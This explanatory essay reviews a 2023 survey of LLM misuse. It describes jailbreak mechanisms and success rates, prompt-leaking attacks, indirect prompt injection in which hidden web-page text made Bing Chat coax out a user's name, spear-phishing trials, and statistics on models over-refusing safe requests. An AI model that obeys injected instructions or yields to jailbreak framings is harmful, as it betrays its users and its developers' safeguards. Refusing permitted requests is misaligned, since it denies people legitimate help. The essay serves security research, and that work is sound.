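# "Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes" (Mozes et al., 2023): the survey's classification of misuse, its evidence and its conclusions

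## The survey, its three categories and the literature behind them

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which uses an LLM, to the public in November 2022, and it reportedly had 100 million users two months later. The same ability lets an LLM draft both business letters and fraudulent ones. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on what criminals and other malicious users might do with LLMs, what developers do to stop them, and how those efforts fail.

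Maximilian Mozes was then finishing a doctorate at University College London (UCL) on attacks against language-processing programs. Two of his co-authors, Lewis Griffin of UCL and Bennett Kleinberg of Tilburg University and UCL, were his supervisors, according to *LLMs for Evil*, an episode of the Data Skeptic podcast on which he was a guest. The remaining author, Xuanli He, also worked at UCL. The funding came from UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime, which studies how new technology may change crime.

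Events earlier in 2023 explain why the survey appeared that August. In March, Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that ChatGPT could help with fraud, disinformation and cybercrime. In July, security researchers reported two tools made for criminals. WormGPT, which its makers built on the freely downloadable model GPT-J, would write malware (harmful software). FraudGPT offered both malware and phishing emails, which trick the reader into giving up a password or opening an infected file.

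After only its first round of training, an LLM will continue almost any text, including a phishing email. Developers restrict this behaviour in several ways. In safety training, they train the model further to give acceptable answers and refuse harmful requests. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the developers adjust the LLM until its answers score well. A system prompt requires no further training. It is a set of instructions from the developer that the software places before the user's text each time it calls the model. Snapchat, for example, used one to instruct its chatbot not to give opinions on politics or religion. Many services add a content filter, a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those that break the rules. In red teaming,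 people or other LLMs deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developers learn where it fails.

### Threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities

The survey sorts the literature on all this into three categories with fifteen entries.

| Category | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Fraud and impersonation | Scam emails; text in another person's style |
| | Malware | Harmful code, also for people who cannot program |
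| | Scientific misconduct | Machine-written essays and papers that a student or scholar passes off as original |
| | Misinformation | False news and posts in bulk |
| | Data memorisation | The model reproduces passages of its training data, personal details included |
| | Data poisoning | Someone plants examples in the training data to change the model's behaviour |
| Prevention measures | Detecting AI text | Watermarks and classifiers that tell machine text from human text |
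| | Red teaming | Deliberate attempts to find a model's failures |
| | Content filtering | A separate check on input or output |
| | RLHF | Training towards answers that people prefer |
| | Safety by instruction | A request in the prompt for, say, unbiased answers |
| | Methods against memorisation | Training that discourages verbatim repetition or hides private details |
| | Methods against poisoning | Finding planted examples, or the words that trigger them |
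| Vulnerabilities | Prompt injection | Text that extracts or overrides the system prompt |
| | Jailbreaking | Wording that gets an answer which safety training should refuse |

Some entries fit their categories only loosely. Red teaming finds failures but does not prevent them by itself. The authors concede that plagiarism need not be a crime, but they include it because it damages science.

A diagram in the survey links the three categories in a loop. What an LLM can generate creates threats, prevention measures reduce them, and flaws in those measures allow the threats to return. For example, a chatbot can write a scam email, so its developers train it to refuse. A swindler then finds a wording the developers did not think of, and the chatbot writes the email. They can train against that wording too, but the swindler can look for another. It is doubtful that this cycle ever ends. Mozes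 and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Yotam Wolf and colleagues (2023), who argue that any method which weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it entirely leaves the model open to prompts that bring it out again.

The term "vulnerability" is central to the survey, and Mozes and colleagues use it in an unusually narrow sense. They start from the definition given by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which calls a vulnerability a weakness that an attacker can exploit and recognises three types. A flaw is unintended functionality caused by poor design or a programming mistake. A feature is intended functionality that an attacker can misuse. A user error is a mistake by someone who uses or runs the system, such as an administrator. Mozes and colleagues count only flaws as vulnerabilities, and only those flaws "resulting from imperfect prevention measures".

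The survey's definitions have odd results. WormGPT is built on GPT-J, which has no safety training to get around, so it poses threats but need not have any vulnerabilities. Memorisation is unintended and attackers can exploit it, so it is a flaw in the Centre's sense. Yet the survey classes it as a threat, alongside scam emails, because it exists before anyone tries to prevent it. The survey also classes data poisoning as a threat, although the model is then the target of the attack, not the tool.

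Security engineers usually put vulnerabilities before threats, the reverse of the order that Mozes and colleagues chose. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define a threat as a potential harmful event "enabled by a vulnerability". The vulnerability may lie anywhere in the design, implementation, integration or operation of a system, whether or not the system has safeguards, and they sort vulnerabilities by eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. Under this definition, leaked and poisoned training data need no special treatment. But the order in Mozes et al. does suit plain misuse, which doesn't depend on a flaw in the system. A model that writes a good phishing email is doing what its designers built it to do, which is to write good emails, and an attacker has a safeguard to break only once someone tries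 to forbid phishing.

The best-known earlier classification, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2022), lists 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as leaked private data, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from the way people interact with chatbots, and environmental and economic harms. The 2023 survey is much narrower and mostly leaves aside unintended harm, but it has separate categories for defences and for the attacks on them.

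### How the authors chose their papers

Mozes and colleagues chose the papers from their own knowledge of the field and do not claim to be complete. This let them include work that was only days old, which is useful in a fast-moving field, but readers cannot tell which papers they left out or why. Their own work is well represented. Of the six defences against poisoning that they describe individually, two are by co-author He. They credit one of these with a "near-perfect defense", which may be fair but is solely the team's own judgement.

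*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, is a systematic review. It followed PRISMA, a set of review guidelines from medicine, and reports its search terms and the number of references at each step. The team found 2,217 references in four databases, of which 214 were duplicates. They discarded 1,487 more by title and 80 by abstract, read the remaining 436 in full, and dropped 199 of those as thin or marginal. That left 81 literature reviews, which they set aside for comparison, and 156 papers that propose attacks or defences. They found 42 more papers in the bibliographies of the chosen ones, for a total of 198.

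Such a procedure still requires judgement (the team calls part of the full-text reading "subjective"), but another group could repeat the search and dispute the result. The 2023 survey would have needed to adapt it, because Moia and colleagues study attacks on LLM systems and expressly leave out the consequences of misuse, which largely excludes scam emails. The informal method is also still in use. Natanzi and Tang began with papers they knew and followed the citations, and they too disclaim completeness.

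Mozes and colleagues recorded whether 93 of the papers had passed peer review, the check by independent experts that scientific journals and conferences require before they publish. The count leaves out papers cited in passing, such as those that introduce a model or a dataset. Of the 36 papers on threats, 27 had passed, compared with 20 of the 42 on prevention measures and only three of the 15 on vulnerabilities. The remaining 43 papers, or 46%, were preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review.

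These figures describe one team's selection, so they don't measure how much of the field went unreviewed. The score for threats is good largely because the authors could draw on data poisoning research going back to work on spam filters in 2004. On fraud, one of the crimes that prompted Europol's warning, they rely on a single preprint by Julian Hazell and on press reports. On malware, they rely mostly on articles from security firms and news sites. All three papers they review on vulnerabilities date from before ChatGPT's release. Everything the survey reports about prompt injection and jailbreaking in ChatGPT and its rivals comes from preprints, the press or online posts.

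The authors openly acknowledge the difficulty. They cite an opinion piece in which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna urge the public and regulators to rely on peer-reviewed work rather than debates about existential threats from AI. The authors respond that in such a fast-moving field, much of the work that attracts public attention will inevitably be tentative. They also call peer review "critical" for identifying which problems are pressing, and add that the following months would show how many of the papers on security problems passed it.

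### What became of the twelve preprints

It is now possible to check the twelve unreviewed papers on vulnerabilities. Five appear in the survey under prompt injection. Hezekiah Branch and colleagues (2022) overrode the instructions of text classifiers. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) measured how often models reveal a secret prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) hid instructions in material that a chatbot retrieves, such as web pages. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023) hid them in images and sounds. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024; preprint February 2023) showed how an attacker could slip examples into training data that developers download from the web.

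Seven papers, all from 2023, concern jailbreaking. Andy Zou and colleagues used automated search to find strings of characters that undo a model's refusals. Haoran Li and colleagues extracted personal data from ChatGPT, and Huachuan Qiu and colleagues hid harmful requests in translation tasks. Daniel Kang and colleagues borrowed techniques from traditional hacking. Alexander Wei and colleagues studied why safety training fails. Gelei Deng and colleagues trained a model to write jailbreaks, while Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected jailbreaks that people share online.

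| Preprint | Reviewed publication | Change of title |
|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues | Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, November 2023 | Formerly *More than you've asked for* |
| Li and colleagues | Findings of the conference EMNLP, December 2023 | |
| Wei and colleagues | NeurIPS, December 2023 | |
| Deng and colleagues | Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, February 2024 | From *Jailbreaker* to *MasterKey* |
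| Carlini and colleagues | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, May 2024 | |
| Kang and colleagues | IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops, May 2024 | |
| Zhang and colleagues | Conference on Language Modeling, October 2024 | Formerly *Prompts should not be seen as secrets* |
| Shen and colleagues | ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, October 2024 | |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | None known | |
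| Branch and colleagues | None known | |
| Qiu and colleagues | None known | |
| Zou and colleagues | None known | |

Eight of the twelve passed peer review, all within about fourteen months of the survey. Two of the eight appeared at workshops, where review is usually lighter than at a main conference, so a strict reader may count only six. The workshop papers qualify by the survey's own standard, since one of its three reviewed papers on vulnerabilities, by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, was also a workshop paper. Greshake and colleagues had changed their title in May 2023, three months before the survey cited the old one.

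The publication record of the survey's other sources is similarly mixed. The survey cites a paper on recovering training images from image generators as a preprint, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2023, according to the *Nicholas Carlini* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography. In 2025, that page still listed no reviewed version of a preprint by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues on hidden triggers in language models.

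Reviewers at these venues judge whether a paper's experiments support its claim and whether the claim is new, but they seldom run the attack themselves. Their approval makes it more credible that the attack worked on the models tested, at the time they were tested. It is not evidence that the attack works on later models or that any criminal has used it. Papers can also grow during review. The survey reports that Shen and colleagues found 666 jailbreak prompts online, whereas the version published in 2024 analyses 1,405.

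A missing venue also doesn't count for much against a paper. The work on computer-generated strings is probably among the most influential of the twelve, yet in May 2025 dblp's *Andy Zou* page still listed it only as a preprint. Zou also co-wrote HarmBench, a test suite for such attacks that the machine-learning conference ICML accepted in 2024, and the method is among those HarmBench compares. Many other researchers have run the code, which is a harder test than most reviewers apply.

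Mozes and colleagues call for peer review, but their survey is itself a preprint. As of November 2025, dblp still listed no journal or conference version.

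## Scam emails and malware: safety training and jailbreaking

Phishing fits the survey's loop better than any other threat. The survey's main source on it is *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023), a study of spear phishing, or phishing tailored to one person. Hazell collected the Wikipedia pages of British Members of Parliament, had GPT-3.5 condense them into short biographies, and used OpenAI's models to write emails to more than 600 MPs. In the published samples, a supposed constituent asks the MP to open an attached report. The sample from GPT-3, an older model, could have gone to any MP, while GPT-4's mentioned the recipient's trade-union family. Hazell put the cost at a fraction of a cent per email, and estimated that Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 for $10 in under two hours.

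The low price matters because a scammer who has to research each target by hand can profitably pursue only the rich and powerful. If the research and writing cost a cent, tailored emails to ordinary people become profitable too. But Hazell never sent the emails, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would fall for them. Mozes and colleagues also point out that it offers examples but no measurements of quality.

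The survey has even less on malware and impersonation. It cites demonstrations that LLMs can write harmful code, and press reports of phone scams with imitated voices. It treats WormGPT and FraudGPT as proof that criminals had already adopted the technology. The existence of these tools shows that somebody expected to find buyers, but not how many people bought them or whether they worked better than an ordinary chatbot. Hazell also cites the security company Darktrace, which saw a 135% increase in new kinds of social engineering attack (attacks that trick people, not machines) among its customers between January and February 2023. Darktrace attributed the rise to chatbots, but a jump over two months is weak evidence of its cause, and the company sells protection against such attacks.

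### Do people click?

Two later teams did send emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 participants into four groups and compared an automated tool with human experts. The tool also researched its targets, and its profiles of them were accurate in 88% of cases.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial among 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. Their software searched the web for each email address. LLMs running on the team's own machines then summarised the results, picked a suitable invented sender and wrote the email. Each email cost about three cents. For comparison, a security researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand, with five minutes to research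 each one and two to write it. Other employees received one of two generic emails.

| Trial | Kind of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Control | 12% |
| | Personal, by human experts | 54% |
| | Personal, by AI alone | 54% |
| | Personal, by AI with human help | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, by a person | 4.1% |
| | Generic, by an LLM | 3.7% |
| | Personal, by LLMs | 10.0% |
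| | Personal, by a person | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by LLM "almost triples" the click rate. This estimate is probably too high, because everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, whereas most of those who received a generic one had none, and the two groups may differ in other ways. The team also sent generic emails to some employees with public information, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the subgroup. Compared with those rates, personalisation comes closer to doubling the click rate. The gain almost disappears among the employees with the most public information, of whom only 6.3% clicked on a personalised email.

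The university raised the click figures by letting the emails through its spam filter, which real attackers cannot count on, but lowered them by warning staff beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming. The figures also measure clicks, which are only the first step of a fraud.

The trials had conflicting results on whether LLMs can match a human expert. Heiding and colleagues had an average of about 25 people per group, so their experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Czybik and colleagues used freely available models with little tuning and regard their result as a lower bound. The comparison may not matter much to a criminal, since the researcher spent almost 12 hours on 100 emails and got 24 clicks, while the LLMs wrote over 3,000 emails and got 330.

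### Red teaming, RLHF and content filters

Developers need to know what a model will do under pressure before they can train it to behave differently. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe one of the largest early attempts to find out. Anthropic, where the team worked, paid 324 crowdworkers to get harmful statements out of a chatbot, and they made 38,961 attempts. The chatbot ran on one of four types of model, each in three sizes: 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. (The survey gives the middle size as 23 billion, which is a slip.)

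The first type, a plain model, had no safeguards. The second received a prompt with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The third used rejection sampling. It generated 16 answers, a scoring model ranked them, and the worker saw only the two least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF.

The models that used rejection sampling resisted attacks best at every size, although often by giving evasive answers. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no such trend. The prompted model did not resist significantly better than the plain one. This surprised the team, because the same kind of prompt had done well in their earlier tests with fixed questions. A safeguard can evidently do well in such tests but not against people who are trying to defeat it. Even this test was fairly mild, since the attackers were not specialists and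 about 50 of them made about 80% of the attempts.

The survey also reviews work by Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022), who had one LLM write attacks on another because red teaming with people is slow. With simple prompting, 3.7% of the target model's replies were offensive. After they trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, the share rose to about 40%.

Red teaming also supplies material for RLHF. At each turn of the conversation, Ganguli and colleagues showed the worker two answers and asked which was more harmful. The scoring model learns from many such choices to give every answer a score, r. The usual formula connects scores and choices as follows:

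P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, A's chance is 73%. The developers adjust the scoring model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. Reinforcement learning then makes the LLM more likely to give high-scoring answers, so if people consistently prefer a polite refusal to a finished phishing email, the LLM learns to refuse.

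A content filter, by contrast, leaves the LLM unchanged and can block an answer that the LLM would otherwise give. One filter in the survey checks for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, but a good phishing email contains none of these. A request for a courteous email to an MP about an attached report reads the same whether the attachment is a report or a virus, so neither a filter nor a well-trained model can detect the malicious request from its wording alone.

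Training a model to err on the safe side can make it refuse harmless requests. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that a model can be harmless by refusing to help with anything, so they also trained their scoring model on helpfulness. *XSTest* (2023) measures how often models refuse safe requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make someone explode with laughter. According to the survey, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused almost 40% of the 200 safe prompts, and GPT-4 refused 6%. *XSTest* attributes the problem to oversensitivity to certain words and phrases. Changing the system prompt helped, but not reliably. Both models date from 2023, so the figures do not describe current chatbots, but the gap between the two models suggests that the problem depends heavily on how developers train them.

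### Why jailbreaks work

GPT-4 would refuse a direct request for a spear phishing email, but Hazell got round this by approaching the task indirectly. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two general reasons why such evasions succeed.

They call one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user may ask the model to begin its answer with words that never begin a refusal. The instruction is harmless in itself, so the model follows it. A refusal would then be an unlikely continuation, so the model answers the harmful request.

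The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model's first round of training covers a much wider variety of text than its safety training does, so the model can understand some requests that it hasn't learned to refuse. For example, GPT-4 could read a request in an unusual encoding, but its safety training had probably never included refusals of requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in red teaming. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude none. The best single attack on GPT-4 combined several techniques and succeeded on 94% of the requests, while another combination succeeded on 84% with Claude. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The team also tried the three best attacks on 317 further requests, which they had not seen while designing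 the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

Control experiments support the explanation. When the team replaced the prescribed opening with a neutral greeting, that attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. Another attack, which told the model not to use common refusal phrases, worked 25% of the time but never worked when the team reversed its rules. This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not examine either model's internals or training data. They also counted any answer that addressed the request as a success, without checking whether it was accurate or would have helped a criminal.

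The results for Claude show why it is hard to train against jailbreaks one at a time. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play setting, and the other kinds of attack still worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques.

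A more capable model can be more vulnerable to jailbreaking. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded requests, which protected it from an attack that GPT-4 was vulnerable to. Wei and colleagues therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode a message, for example, will miss a harmful request in it. Mozes and colleagues weaken this point when they summarise it as saying that safety mechanisms should be considered as relevant as the model's original training, because a company could make safety its top priority and still use a filter less sophisticated than its chatbot.

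*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims* (2025) studied phishing at every stage the survey describes, from jailbreak to victim. The researchers jailbroke commercial chatbots to obtain phishing emails and sent the emails to 108 older volunteers in California, some of whom clicked. Meta's chatbot wrote one of the successful emails without objection, although the request openly stated its malicious purpose, so in that case there was hardly any safeguard to bypass.

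### Is there a limit in principle?

Mozes and colleagues suggest that the problem may be more fundamental than a flaw in any particular safeguard. They rely chiefly on *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), which treats an LLM as a mixture of two modes, one well-behaved and one badly behaved. Before anyone types a prompt, the bad mode has a small weight, α, which safety training reduces.

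Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how a prompt can raise the weight again. Suppose the bad mode has a weight of 1 in 1,000, so the odds are 1 to 999. If an attacker writes a sentence that is twice as likely to occur in the bad mode as in the good one, the odds double. After ten such sentences, they are 1,024 to 999, and the bad mode has a weight of about 51%. After twenty, it has about 99.9%. If better training made the bad mode a thousand times rarer to begin with, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences to reach the same weight.

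The main theorem generalises this calculation. It guarantees that a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences exists that brings the model's behaviour to within a small margin, ε, of the bad mode's. Here β measures how easy it is to tell the modes apart from one sentence; in the example it is log 2. A system prompt only makes the necessary attack longer, roughly in proportion to its own length. Choosing the best of n answers adds log n inside the bracket. Rejection sampling from 16 answers, the method that did best against the crowdworkers, would add just four sentences in the example.

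The proof depends on assumptions that may not hold for real models. Any model's output can be divided into two modes on paper, but the theorem also requires that the modes remain distinguishable however long the text grows, and that the bad mode stays bad after every possible prompt. The second condition is especially demanding, since a mode that usually writes phishing emails but refuses after certain prompts would not satisfy it. An attacker also has no direct access to the bad mode to copy its sentences.

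Wolf and colleagues tested their theory indirectly by training a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and feeding its sentences to the normal chat version. The chat version began to behave badly after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. The behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the experiment makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it applies to fraud or malware. They also found signs that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would shorten the attack, but they present this as a conjecture.

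The survey's second theoretical source is *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, in which El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue that a model cannot be both highly accurate and secure. Their argument concerns training data and has little to do with jailbreaking. Developers train large models on text from many people, some of whom may be malicious, and training in effect averages their contributions. Because honest people write very differently from one another, a malicious contributor is hard to tell from an unusual honest one. The model loses accuracy if developers discard or limit unusual contributions, or if they blur the data to protect privacy. Mozes and colleagues describe this too broadly, as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness against "adversarial interventions" in general. The argument about training data gives no reason to think that a model must become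 less accurate to resist a hostile prompt.

Mozes et al. also apply Wolf and colleagues' result too broadly when they extend it to "any mechanism" that reduces unwanted behaviour without eliminating it. The theorem covers RLHF, system prompts and the choice among several answers, but not a separate content filter, which can block a harmful answer no matter how likely the LLM was to produce it. An attacker then has to find a prompt that makes the LLM write a harmful answer that the filter fails to recognise. Such a prompt is harder to find, and the proof does not guarantee that one exists.

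The survey reports that Xinyue Shen and colleagues tested three filtering systems against jailbreaks in 2023, and that all three reduced the attacks' success only marginally. Those were early systems, so the result is a poor guide to how well current filters work.

Even a very good filter protects only the service that runs it, so it can't stop a criminal from writing scam emails with a privately run model. Czybik and colleagues chose downloadable models because a criminal who runs an LLM privately avoids the scrutiny of a commercial service.

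## Hostile text: prompt injection and poisoned training data

Suppose a company runs an assistant that summarises web pages. In the system prompt, the company tells it to be brief, stay neutral on politics and keep these rules secret. A user opens a page about a local election and asks for a summary. In text that the browser does not display, a stranger has told any AI reading the page to recommend one of the candidates. The assistant receives the system prompt, the request and the page as a single text, and it may well follow the stranger's instruction.

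Mozes and colleagues define prompt injection as extracting or manipulating an LLM's system prompt through prompting. They describe two types, using names from Perez and Ribeiro. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to reveal its system prompt. In goal hijacking, the attacker gets the model to ignore its system prompt and do something else.

### Prompt leaking

An LLM asked to reveal its secret prompt may invent one, so its answer is weak evidence of a leak unless someone knows the real prompt. The survey relies on the 2023 version of a study by Zhang and colleagues, who gave models known prompts and then tried to extract them. Using five handwritten requests, they succeeded in more than 60% of cases with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the freely available Vicuna-13B, on every set of prompts they tested.

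The 2024 version covers 11 models and adds 100 requests that GPT-4 wrote by paraphrasing the first five. It counts a prompt as approximately recovered if the attacker's best guess contains at least 90% of it in the right order. By that measure, the average success rate ranged from 68% on Alpaca-7B, a small model, to 95% on the largest chat version of Llama 2. The attack recovered 86% of GPT-4's prompts, for less than a dollar each. The team also trained a second model to compare the answers to different requests, on the theory that only genuine leaks would match one another. Guesses that this model rated with high confidence were right more than 90% of the time on most of the models attacked, so a real attacker could usually tell when the attack had worked.

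Zhang and colleagues tested a simple filter that blocks any answer sharing five consecutive words with the system prompt. It stopped the original attack completely on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team then asked models to disguise their answers in a way that the attacker could undo. Alpaca-7B rarely managed this, but the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna leaked 35% of its prompts past the filter, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 leaked 72%. The filter protected the weakest model best because that model could not follow the attacker's instructions. Encoded jailbreaks failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo for much the same reason.

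Commercial services also leaked their prompts. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, was instructed not to discuss its prompt. A request for it in English failed, probably because of an output filter, but a request in Japanese succeeded. The team compared the prompt it extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet with a version that an Anthropic employee had published. The two differed by three missing sentences and one extra, possibly because Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime.

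*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) tests a different defence, replacing the system prompt with an obfuscated one. About 27 of the 105 requests recovered at least an approximate copy of an ordinary prompt that made the model talk like a pirate. None recovered anything from the obfuscated prompts. However, the requests predate the defence, and an attacker who knew about it would presumably try others.

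The damage from a leak depends on what the prompt contains. Mozes and colleagues worry that a leaked prompt helps attackers get around the safety instructions. Natanzi and Tang consider a leak minor if it exposes only general guidance, but serious if it exposes passwords or private data. They advise developers to assume that attackers can recover the prompt. Leaking the election assistant's rules would embarrass no one, but for some companies the prompt is most of the product, because anyone can use the underlying model.

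### Instructions from a stranger

A user can attempt goal hijacking by typing an instruction that contradicts the developer's. Branch and colleagues tried this on four text classifiers, using 40 examples for each, and found all four susceptible. Three of them (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa) are not built to follow instructions, so their wrong answers may be due more to the extra words interfering with classification than to the models following the instruction.

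Users who hijack their own assistant mostly spoil their own answers, but the attack is more serious when someone else writes the text, as on the election page. Greshake and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it mainly on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open through a sidebar in Microsoft's browser. The team put invisible instructions into pages stored on their own computers, opened the pages and asked Bing Chat questions.

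Bing Chat summarised search results wrongly when a page contained instructions to do so. Other pages described a person with conservative or liberal views and included instructions to give answers that person would like. The answers then leaned the same way, even on subjects the page had not mentioned. In one long conversation, Bing Chat had hidden instructions to find out the user's real name without arousing suspicion. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about plans for the next day, the user's job, and whether the user published under a pen name. Once it had a name, it urged the user to follow a link that contained the name in scrambled form. Following the link would have sent the name to the attacker.

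Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it accepted similar text from a web page, evidently because Microsoft filtered only what users typed.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrate the attack but report no success rates, so their work shows that it is possible but not how reliable it is. Some of the most alarming cases ran only in mock applications the team built. In one, an email made an assistant forward that same email to everyone in the address book. In another, the assistant saved the hostile instruction in its long-term memory and followed it again in a later session. An attack on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs.

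### What counts as prompt injection

The election page doesn't fit the survey's definition well. The stranger never sees the system prompt and need not know that it exists. If the hidden text is only an instruction to write a false summary, the assistant can comply without breaking any of the company's rules. Mozes and colleagues say that jailbreaking, "in contrast to prompt injection", does not necessarily require access to the system prompt, but most prompt injection does not require it either.

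Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguishes it from jailbreaking differently. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complains that people keep confusing the two terms. He uses "prompt injection" only for attacks on applications that join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, and "jailbreaking" for attempts to defeat the safety filters in the model itself (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). By these definitions, the election page is a case of injection, while someone who gets around the filters of a privately run model with no system prompt to obtain a scam email is only jailbreaking.

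Other definitions let prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) introduces them together as attempts to override a prompt or a safety rule, and calls them "closely related and often overlapping". Natanzi and Tang say that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of injection. The broadest definition comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of the ten main risks in LLM applications. The list's August 2026 edition counts even a legitimate user's input as injection if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The 2025 edition classed jailbreaking as a form of injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology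 problem causing security teams real risks*.

| Source | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | Extracting or manipulating the system prompt | Prompts that produce undesirable behaviour |
| Willison | Attacks on applications that mix trusted and untrusted text | Attacks on the safety filters in the model |
| Li and Fung | Input meant to override the intended prompt or safety rules | Overlaps with injection |
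| Natanzi and Tang | Making a system treat an attacker's content as instructions | Can be a subclass or goal of injection |
| OWASP | Input that changes behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | A form of injection (2025 edition) |

The choice matters to anyone buying protection, because a product that catches jailbreaks may miss the attack on the election page entirely. A jailbreaker is a user who wants something the model ought to refuse. On the election page, the user is the victim, and safety training doesn't teach models to refuse requests like recommending a candidate. Pillar Security, itself a vendor, complains that other vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which of these attacks they mean.

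Natanzi and Tang's definition fits the example best because it requires only that the system treat an attacker's content as an instruction, whether or not that instruction conflicts with the system prompt or a safety rule.

### A flaw in a safeguard, or in the model?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes prompt injection in a way that is hard to reconcile with the survey's loop.

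SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field of a web form, such as the name field, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database stores the hostile text as a name. An LLM has no equivalent separation. It receives both the developer's rules and a stranger's input as text, and continues whatever text it receives. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

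Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaked at least 86% of their prompts on average, even though all of them receive special markers showing where the system prompt ends and the user's text begins. Developers now also train models to give real instructions priority over text in the data that resembles instructions. David C considers such methods useful but thinks prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is. This is a judgement based on how LLMs work, not a proof. A model without a built-in boundary between instructions and data might still learn to respect one nearly always, but nobody could guarantee that it would against a determined attacker.

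If David C is right, the weakness exists before anyone adds a safeguard. The stranger could still control the election assistant's summary if the assistant had no rules. Under the survey's narrow definition, however, an assistant without rules would have no vulnerability. The Centre's broader definition covers the case as a misused "feature", since the assistant is meant to follow instructions.

The survey's view has some merit, however. Mozes and colleagues introduce the system prompt as a common way of preventing unwanted output, and sometimes it serves that purpose. The rule about political neutrality, for example, is a safeguard. If the hidden paragraph makes the assistant recommend a candidate, the safeguard has failed and the behaviour it was meant to prevent has returned, as the loop predicts.

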